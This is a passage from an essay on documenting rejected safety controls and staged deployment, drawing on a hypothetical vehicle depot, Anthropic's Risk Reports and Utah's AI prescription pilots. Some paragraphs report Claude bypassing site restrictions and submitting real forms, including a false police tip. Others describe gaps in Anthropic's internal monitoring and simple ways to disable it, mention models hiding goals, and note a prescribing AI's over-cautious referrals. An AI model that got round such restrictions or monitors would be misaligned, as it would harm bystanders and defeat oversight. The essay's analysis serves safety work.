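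By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that the scanner misses fewer than one in 100 of the people the detector misses would require it to catch all of 299 such people. In normal traffic, the depot would need about eight months to collect that many detector misses. It could collect them sooner by having staff in dark coats cross a test track at dusk, but the result would apply only to similar conditions. Combined with the detector's miss rate, this scanner result would support a claim of one joint miss in 100,000 encounters. To support the target of one in a million, the scanner would have to catch all of about 3,000 people the detector had missed.

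For some of the failures that Dung and Mai consider, such as a highly capable model that hides its real goals, developers have few or no real cases to count and have to rely on argument. The depot can count how often its scanner and detector miss the same people. If the scanner catches nearly everyone the detector misses, the depot can drop the ensemble and lose little protection. If the scanner misses the same people, more detectors trained on the same pictures are unlikely to help, and the speed limit becomes the most important control to keep.

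## Whether anyone can check a claim that a control was not feasible

Suppose the depot installs the laser scanner, caps the speed at crossings and decides against the ensemble. Three years later, a new safety engineer opens the hazard log. If it contains only implemented controls, as Bloomfield and colleagues expect, she finds the scanner and the speed cap but no mention of an ensemble. The log would look the same whether her predecessors had priced an ensemble and turned it down or nobody had thought of one.

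She needs to know which it was. If nobody considered an ensemble, she should analyse one from scratch. If somebody refused it because verification would cost £400,000, she can start by asking for a new quote. Such obstacles sometimes shrink fast. The computation needed to run Anthropic's classifiers, for example, fell quickly. A team that had refused the first design would have needed a reason to look again, which a log without refusals would not have provided.

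The log is only one of a project's records, however. In Bloomfield and colleagues' templates, the safety case must also include an argument that the risk is ALARP. The evidence they list for this argument includes notes from sessions in which engineers suggested possible controls, proof that people with ML experience considered those controls, and trade-off results for each control's cost and expected improvement. A contractor that kept all this and followed the Ministry of Defence's rule about recording rejected controls would leave the new engineer most of what she needs, though she might have to search old minutes to find it.

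Frontier AI developers have borrowed the safety case from other industries, but Feakins and colleagues complain that they mostly use it to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries keep one from the start of development until they retire the system. An argument that begins with tests on the finished model would not normally include a design that the developer rejected a year earlier.

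### An entry for a refused control

The depot could solve its problem by adding a few lines to the log. This entry uses the invented costs and risks from the earlier example of the twelve-vehicle fleet.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Vehicle moving at speed towards a person its detector has missed |
| Control refused | Ensemble of detectors on all twelve vehicles |
| Reason | Feasible to build, but the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit |
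| Cost | £424,000, of which £400,000 is for verification |
| Benefit | £12,000 over ten years, so the most the depot has to spend is £36,000 |
| Least certain figure | The assumption that an ensemble would halve the risk, which nobody has tested on this site |
| Decided by | Site director, on the safety engineer's advice, 4 May 2026 |
| Reopen if | A supplier offers verification for £12,000 or less, the fleet reaches 100 vehicles, a detector misses a person on site, or two years pass |

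A reviewer could test most of this in a few days by asking a second supplier to price the verification, redoing the arithmetic and finding out where the £400,000 came from. The reviewer would be looking for defeaters, which is what Bloomfield and colleagues call reasons to doubt a claim in a safety argument. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the support for it. A similar depot that runs an ensemble for £30,000 would be a rebutting defeater. It would be an undercutting defeater if the £400,000 estimate came from a supplier that sells single detectors, because the figure might still be right, but the depot should get another estimate.

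The "reason" line needs the most care, because people use "infeasible" in several senses. If the depot had written that nobody could build such an ensemble, one working example elsewhere would refute it. A claim about cost has to be supported by price quotes and a risk estimate. The hardest claim to check is that a safeguard would put a company too far behind its rivals. A reviewer would have to know how long the safeguard would take, how close the rivals are and what they would do in the meantime, and the rivals keep much of this secret.

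### What the standards require

Outside British defence work, the rules on recording refusals are looser. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes closest to requiring an entry like the depot's. A company that wants certification has to write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and excludes. But the company checks its choices against the standard's annex, which lists mostly organisational controls, such as assigning responsibilities and documenting data. An ensemble of pedestrian detectors is not on the list, so the depot could refuse to use one without mentioning it. The depot could also justify excluding a listed control without giving a cost.

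The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, asks organisations to document how they will respond to their most important risks and what risk remains afterwards. A team can do that thoroughly without naming the control that would have reduced the remaining risk. The depot's team, for example, could truthfully write that the vehicles may still miss people in dark coats at dusk, without mentioning the ensemble.

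The EU's AI Act goes a little further for high-risk systems. Their technical documentation must describe the risk management that Article 9 requires and "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to comply with the Act. A regulator could reasonably expect this to cover a developer's decision to reject an ensemble of detectors, since the developer traded better detection for a lower cost. The developer could answer that the requirement concerns the solutions it adopted, and explain only why its single detector is good enough. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody has had to settle this question.

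In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose adding a hazard log to each system card, the document in which developers describe an AI system's abilities, tests and limits. The log would list the harms that a developer found before release, give each a public identifier and describe the safeguards against it. The card would also record hazards that the developer fixed later.

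Their example is a health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer makes a separate safety check more sensitive to celebrity names, tells the chatbot to refer such questions to a doctor, and publishes both changes under the hazard's number. If the team had considered blocking these questions altogether and decided against it, the proposed card has no field where they could have recorded that decision.

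Adding one would be easy. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to be able to read the cards, so that a company could automatically block a release if a hazard had no mitigation status. One such status could be "Refused, review by May 2028", and the same software could remind someone when the review was due.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has promised more than these standards require. It publishes Risk Reports that compare its own position with the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. The first report, from February 2026, makes this comparison for four dangers.

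| Danger | Had its models reached the level of concern? | Did it meet its recommendation for the industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Some had | Yes |
| Automated research | No | Recommendation did not yet apply |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Possibly, with high uncertainty | Yes |
| New chemical and biological weapons | No | Recommendation did not yet apply |

Anthropic therefore reported no gap. Each comparison takes a sentence or two, though the two positive answers rest on longer arguments earlier in the document. The standard requires a "strong argument" that the harm will not happen, and Anthropic judged its own argument strong enough.

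The two negative answers matter more for feasibility. For new weapons, the industry recommendation would probably mean security at about SL4, the level meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic no longer promises to reach that level alone. Because no model had reached the threshold, the comparison did not have to include how far Anthropic was from SL4 or what getting there would cost. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company could have provided the safeguard, only that it was not yet due.

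One passage in the report comes close to the depot's entry because it includes a control, a hazard and a reason. Anthropic had aimed its strongest classifiers at known weapons and had not extended them to every use that might help someone develop a new weapon. It explained that extending them that far could slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and that it was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth that harm to society. Anthropic did not estimate in the report how many researchers the wider classifiers would obstruct or how much risk they would remove, and it promised only to "continue to assess this question".

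Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a condition for reopening the decision. Once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop such a weapon, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to the most likely routes. But Anthropic both defines the threshold and judges when a model has crossed it. The February report used a broader definition, under which significant help to a capable team was enough.

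The policy also requires a Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the matching standard. The report must include noteworthy changes to Anthropic's safeguards and any goals it missed. These requirements do not include naming the safeguards Anthropic considered and rejected, or giving their costs. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with its policy and still leave an outsider unable to check a claim that a safeguard was infeasible.

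Even a statement that a safeguard is in place can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a disclosure in Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August, that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. That period almost certainly included February, when Anthropic reported that it met its own recommendation, because Anthropic first activated the filters in May 2025 and the August report covers events up to 15 July 2026. No outside reader of the February report could have found the error.

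Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report is much more exact about the limits of safeguards in use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the August report's account of how Anthropic monitors Claude's work inside the company. One monitor checks a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the most common coding tools might take a significant action. For some other traffic the sample is 0.2%, and staff review about 50 cases a week by hand. These figures let an outsider at least ask what it would cost to check everything. Mowshowitz had expected little from the Risk Reports and now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic is revealing alarming things that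 it did not have to disclose.

### How many developers keep such records

Most developers publish much less. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 1.7 million by mid-2025, and that over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation. Many of those models are small experiments, so the figure is weak evidence about the companies whose models could do serious harm.

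For the larger companies, the best evidence comes from assessments of their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these policies from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. It found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. It also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted every leading practice that at least one of its peers already follows. This is good evidence against any company's claim that better documentation is infeasible, since a competitor already follows each of these practices. It is less certain that one company could afford to adopt them all.

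The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six a D+ or lower. DeepSeek and Mistral failed on safety frameworks. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, and a different panel might grade less harshly, but the gap between the top three and the rest is wide. The institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. It also noted that binding Chinese rules on labelling content and reporting incidents gave companies there a stronger baseline on some measures than Western companies had.

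These grades measure how well companies describe the controls they have or plan to have. A company could earn a high grade without recording any control it decided against, so nobody can use the grades to work out how many controls developers list and then drop. The 2021 remark about a "small subset" remains as hard to test for frontier AI as it was for Adelard's vehicles.

### Who could test a claim

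An HSE inspector can ask to see the depot's calculation. AI companies face no such inspector in most places, so outsiders they invite do the checking.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of Anthropic's February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but criticised the argument for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote two versions of the review, one about the report as it stood in April and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. So an outside review can improve the record, but METR was testing whether a danger had arrived, not whether another safeguard was feasible for Anthropic.

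Under its July policy, Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see almost everything it removes from the public version, and they comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version omits something important.

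Since then, outsiders have gained much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations, including METR, to let them work inside the company within limits. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

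People in this position could test a feasibility claim directly. To find out whether wider weapons classifiers would obstruct biologists, they could ask Anthropic to run them in a shadow deployment, as it did with its 2026 design, and count the legitimate requests that the classifiers would have refused. METR has staff at both companies, so it could also notice when one routinely does what the other calls impossible, although confidentiality might prevent it from saying so. A METR staff member has already tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company knew about. These evaluators are more used to finding weaknesses in existing controls than to auditing the budget for a missing one, and they may need accountants and engineers to help them.

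An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much auditors can learn about the controls a developer rejected will depend on what they are allowed to examine. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own policy, but that review covers procedure, not results. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that an internal compliance check had found a set of evaluations finished three days late. An auditor can easily confirm a missed deadline, but can't judge whether a safeguard was too expensive unless the developer recorded the options it considered and their estimated costs.

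### The case against fuller records

Keeping more records takes time that engineers could spend on controls. The depot would need little extra time. If it refuses four of its seven candidate controls and each entry takes an hour, the records add four hours to the 233 hours of labour that the analysis would need. The burden is heavier at Anthropic, whose February report runs to about 100 pages and whose August report runs to 186. Few people outside the company will read either in full. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose to generate most of a system card automatically, which would work for version numbers and test results. But software cannot supply a team's reason for refusing a control, because that was somebody's judgement.

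Longer records can also make safety work worse. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A team that has to justify every control it rejects may copy the same sentence about gross disproportion into many entries. It may also list fewer candidate controls to avoid having to explain why it rejected them. Williams and Freund describe a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

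The legal risk probably worries companies most. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat a documented risk as evidence of negligence. If a vehicle kills somebody at the depot, the family's lawyer will read out the entry in which the director valued the benefit of an ensemble at £12,000 and declined to buy it. The adviser who told medical-device companies to discuss costs in a separate document was presumably trying to avoid this. In Britain the argument is weaker than it looks, because the burden of proof is on the operator, and an operator with no record will struggle to meet it. A company that refused a control for a bad reason does take a risk by recording that reason, but there is no legal reason to protect it from that risk.

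A better reason for secrecy is that anybody who wants to misuse a model would like to know which checks its developer considered too expensive. AI models might also read such disclosures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Future models may learn from that text in their training data.

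Sidhpurwala and colleagues answer with the history of open-source software. Publishing code led outsiders to find flaws sooner and developers to fix them faster, although critics had expected it to help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish a system's design and general hazards, and share the exact method of an attack only with trusted people. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary code within days, whereas a safeguard that a company refused as too expensive may stay missing for years. In that case, the company could give the full entry to its embedded evaluators at once and publish it when the gap is closed. This problem does not arise for the depot, because nobody gains by learning that its vehicles have only one detector.

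## What to do when no feasible control is left

Suppose the speed limit is the only candidate control the depot can adopt. The vehicles have no room for a scanner, the supplier won't disclose the detector's activations, and the site cannot pay for an ensemble or a control room. The vehicles will still fail to detect some people in dark coats at dusk.

Bloomfield and colleagues list several options for a team that has run out of feasible controls. It can redesign the system, add a monitor, give human operators more control where that is still safe, limit how people use the system, deploy it in a limited capacity to gain confidence, or not deploy it. If the team cannot find feasible operator controls either, the only options listed are limited deployment and no deployment.

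A team with no reasonably practicable control left has met the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, even if its vehicles would kill somebody every month. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore also want the team to consider whether the risk is tolerable.

| Response | Example at the depot | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Fence off the vehicles' lanes and build footbridges | People and vehicles no longer meet, so the detector matters much less |
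| Monitor or more operator control | Post a marshal with a stop button at the busiest crossing | The detector misses as many people, but the marshal may stop the vehicle |
| Limits on use | Drive at walking pace, or only when few people are about | Collisions do less harm, or there are fewer chances of one |
| Limited deployment | Run two vehicles for a year | Each vehicle is as dangerous as before, but the total risk is smaller and the depot collects data |
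| No deployment | Staff go on driving the pallets themselves | The new risk disappears and the old one stays |

### How operating limits shrink the hazard

A speed limit makes a mediocre detector more useful. A vehicle braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 8 metres to stop from 25 kilometres an hour but only about 30 centimetres from 5. If the detector first recognises somebody two metres ahead, the vehicle can stop in time only at the lower speed.

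The depot could also reduce the number of encounters by closing most of its roads to pedestrians while the vehicles ran. Each vehicle might then meet 5 people a day instead of 100. The detector could miss one person in 50,000, instead of one in a million, and would still miss someone only about once every two years and three months. By the 3/p rule, the team would need 150,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3 million.

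That reduction doesn't save any time on the depot's own roads, because the trials there also come a twentieth as often and would still take nearly seven years. It does save time on a test track, where the team could finish in 26 eight-hour days instead of 521 if each of the twelve vehicles met a volunteer once a minute. However, the results would hold only for conditions like those on the track.

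Limits also have drawbacks, because the vehicles move fewer pallets and somebody has to keep people off the roads. Bloomfield and colleagues want a strict definition of the permitted environment, which the team reviews before each mission. They also want the team to explain any new limits to the people who use the system and to whoever is responsible for the risk.

Uber relied on such limits when it removed its one-second braking delay after the Tempe crash. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so at the new top speed of 25 mph the cars needed about 31% of the distance to stop that they needed at 45 mph. A needless stop was probably less dangerous too. The limits therefore partly replaced the delay, but a company can keep its cars slow and on a one-mile loop only while testing them.

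### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic used a much blunter limit in October 2026, when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It did so after Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in internal use, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that US government agencies ran some of the websites and that the impact was minimal.

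In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so adding more restrictions of the same kind would have been a weak response. Checking afterwards had also been slow. Fortune reported in October that one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Without live access, a model under evaluation cannot submit anything to a real site, even if no one has found a reliable way to make it obey.

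The disadvantage is that Anthropic learns less from its tests. Developers run evaluations partly to find out what a model does with real tools, and a model may act differently on a copy of a website, especially if it recognises that it is a copy. The suspension also covered only evaluations, although some of the incidents had happened in internal use. Anthropic might make its tests more realistic by letting models read live pages while software blocks every form they try to submit, but the software would have to withstand a model that looks for ways round it.

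### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah regulators have combined operating limits with staged deployment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive some rules so that a company can test an otherwise restricted AI service. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99, give some family history and upload photographs of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI analyses the photographs and chooses a treatment.

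The usual control on prescriptions is to have a licensed clinician decide on each one. This is feasible, but it uses the scarce and expensive labour that Nolla wants to save. No other control can guarantee that the AI will choose correctly for every face.

Nolla limits the possible harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Its clinicians handle everything else. Isotretinoin, a drug taken by mouth for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, but the AI cannot prescribe it even if it misreads a photograph. A cream can still irritate the skin, and the AI could mistake another condition for acne.

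The oversight then loosens in stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. According to KSL, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it would end nearer the 600th.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to use the waiver for any service outside its approved proposal. This limit matters for evidence as well as safety, because results from acne patients would be weak evidence about other illnesses. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Each of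 these expansions would need its own supervised cases.

### What 100 or 500 supervised cases can show

If physicians found no wrong prescription among the first 100 patients, the 3/p rule would put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. If they found none among 500, the limit would fall to about 0.6%, while a single error among the 500 would raise it to about 0.95%.

Rare errors could easily escape notice:

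| True rate of serious error | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 cases | Chance of seeing at least one in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

An AI that made a serious error for one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of passing both stages with a clean record. If Nolla then treated 100,000 people, about 100 of them would suffer such an error. The weekly sample would find few of these. If it covered one prescription in ten, reviewers would see about one such error for every 10,000 patients. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients should reveal some failures that the sample misses.

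The calculation assumes that the reviewing physician notices every error. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a machine's decision can skew the reviewer's judgement, and they suggest better training and additional checks. If physicians caught only half the errors, the limit supported by a clean record over 500 patients would double to 1.2%.

Fadul says the company had tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If it made no errors in 10,000 cases, and if live patients were similar, the error rate would be below 0.03%. That similarity is hard to achieve, as another Utah pilot suggests. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic, a New York company, has been renewing prescriptions that a doctor first issued. *Prescription Refills by AI?* cites company data in which the AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care test cases.

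Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports live results from the first five months, when a physician still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the other 9%, a second physician thought the first had asked for more information unnecessarily. At least one reviewer found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The earlier figure was a poor guide to these results, but the AI did not necessarily get worse, because renewing an old prescription and planning urgent care are different tasks.

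Doctronic's AI also declined to renew in 28% of cases and referred them to a physician. Reviewers thought 31% of these referrals, or nearly 9% of all requests, were overly cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but it would also change the system they had just spent five months checking, and the new version might approve some requests that the old one had been right to refer.

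Ordinary patients' use of the AI also reveals little about how it responds to people who try to trick it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, reports that outside testers found potential weaknesses to such tricks. The state addresses this risk partly by limiting what the system can do, with hard stops that prevent unauthorised supply of controlled drugs.

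### Why staging suits a cream better than a vehicle

The strongest argument for staged deployment is that some evidence comes only from real use. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a limited early period of use might greatly increase confidence in a new system, if the extra risk during that period is acceptable. They add that a team would probably need to model how its confidence and its claims affect each other as results arrive.

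Nolla's second stage shows how large the extra risk could be. After 100 patients without an error, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician saw it. If the mistake is an unsuitable acne cream, the patient can usually stop using it. At the depot, a detector that missed 3% of people would miss 36 a day across the fleet.

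The depot's worst harm is also too rare to count, but two vehicles running for a year would have 73,000 encounters with people. If the detector missed nobody, the team could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 24,000. Somebody would have to record who was really there, perhaps staff checking the video afterwards. A walking-pace limit and a marshal at the crossing would make most misses harmless while the depot collected the data.

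A team should deploy a system in stages only when warning signs are likely to appear often and do little damage. Staging is hardest to justify when the first visible failure could be catastrophic, or when the system would behave well during a supervised stage and differently afterwards.

### Who bears the risk meanwhile

Nolla's first 100 patients face less risk than those who follow, because a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The next few hundred receive their prescriptions before any review. Later patients benefit from what the physicians learn, and the company also benefits if the evidence helps it expand.

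The agreement puts the legal risk on Nolla, which may not use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* says that the state can end an agreement at any time but is not responsible for what a participant does. An injured patient might still have trouble recovering money. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether Doctronic would have the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts to decide.

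Patients in Utah at least choose to enrol. Visitors who cross the depot's roads have not agreed to take part in a trial, and neither had the people who run the websites that Claude used. A team whose staged deployment can affect bystanders therefore needs tighter limits than one that tests a service on volunteers.

### The dispute over not deploying

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that every refill needs a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals first.

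The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. The AI could not start new treatments or change existing ones, and had to refer complex cases to a physician.

This was a good answer about the danger in April, but it did not justify the later stages. While a physician checks everything, the public is reasonably safe, but the pilot saves little of the physicians' time. Manheim argued more generally that putting a person into each decision often removes the reason for automating it. He proposed a compromise in which people set the limits and review only unusual behaviour. Doctronic's planned third stage is similar, with referrals for difficult cases and random checks on the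 rest.

The case for going ahead is that the present system also harms patients. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, points to a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription.

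If both of Pavelle's figures are right, friction accounts for about 37,500 deaths a year, which is too many to ignore when judging whether a halt is the safe choice. But that figure covers the whole country, and his examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine, which automatic renewal does not fix. The service may also exclude patients who are less used to technology, since they need to go online and photograph an old label (Drug Topics, 2026). Some people with the worst access to doctors may therefore benefit least.

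Few people come to serious harm by waiting for an acne cream, so the main benefit would have to come from freeing dermatologists to treat other patients. Fadul gives the example of patients with melanoma, but the argument works only if dermatologists spend the freed time on such patients.

The two sides also disagree about when evidence of safety is needed. The licensing board expects it before patients face the risk, while the state thinks it can gather it during the pilot, under limits it can tighten. The board's rule is better where an early failure could kill people and could not be undone. The state has the better argument for a reviewed renewal or an acne cream, provided it would stop the pilot if the results were bad. Relations have improved since April. The office and the board set up a joint working group, and Boyd says board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

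### Evidence that could settle a case

Both sides would learn most from comparing the AI with current care. Nolla reports each month how many patients it has treated and what outcomes it has observed, but these reports cannot show what would have happened to the same people without the AI. Utah could randomly assign willing patients to the AI or to an ordinary appointment, then count wrong prescriptions, side effects, missed diagnoses and days without treatment in both groups.

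Such a trial would need far more than 500 people. Suppose that 2% of patients have a serious problem under ordinary care and the AI would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need many more for rarer harms.

For Doctronic, it would help to start with a cheaper test in which physicians review renewals without knowing whether a colleague or the AI made the decision. If they questioned 9% of both kinds, the AI's 91% agreement rate would be no cause for alarm. If they questioned 9% of the AI's decisions but only 2% of their colleagues', the board would have good grounds for keeping a physician involved in every case. The state has begun an independent review, but according to its status page, it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled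 most of those measurements for later stages.

Staff drive the depot's pallets now, so the depot could first record how often their trucks come dangerously close to somebody, then run two driverless vehicles at walking pace on the same roads and count near misses in the same way. If the staff have ten near misses a month and the driverless vehicles have two for the same amount of work, refusing to deploy the vehicles probably leaves people in more danger. If the vehicles have more near misses than the staff even at walking pace, the depot should keep its drivers.
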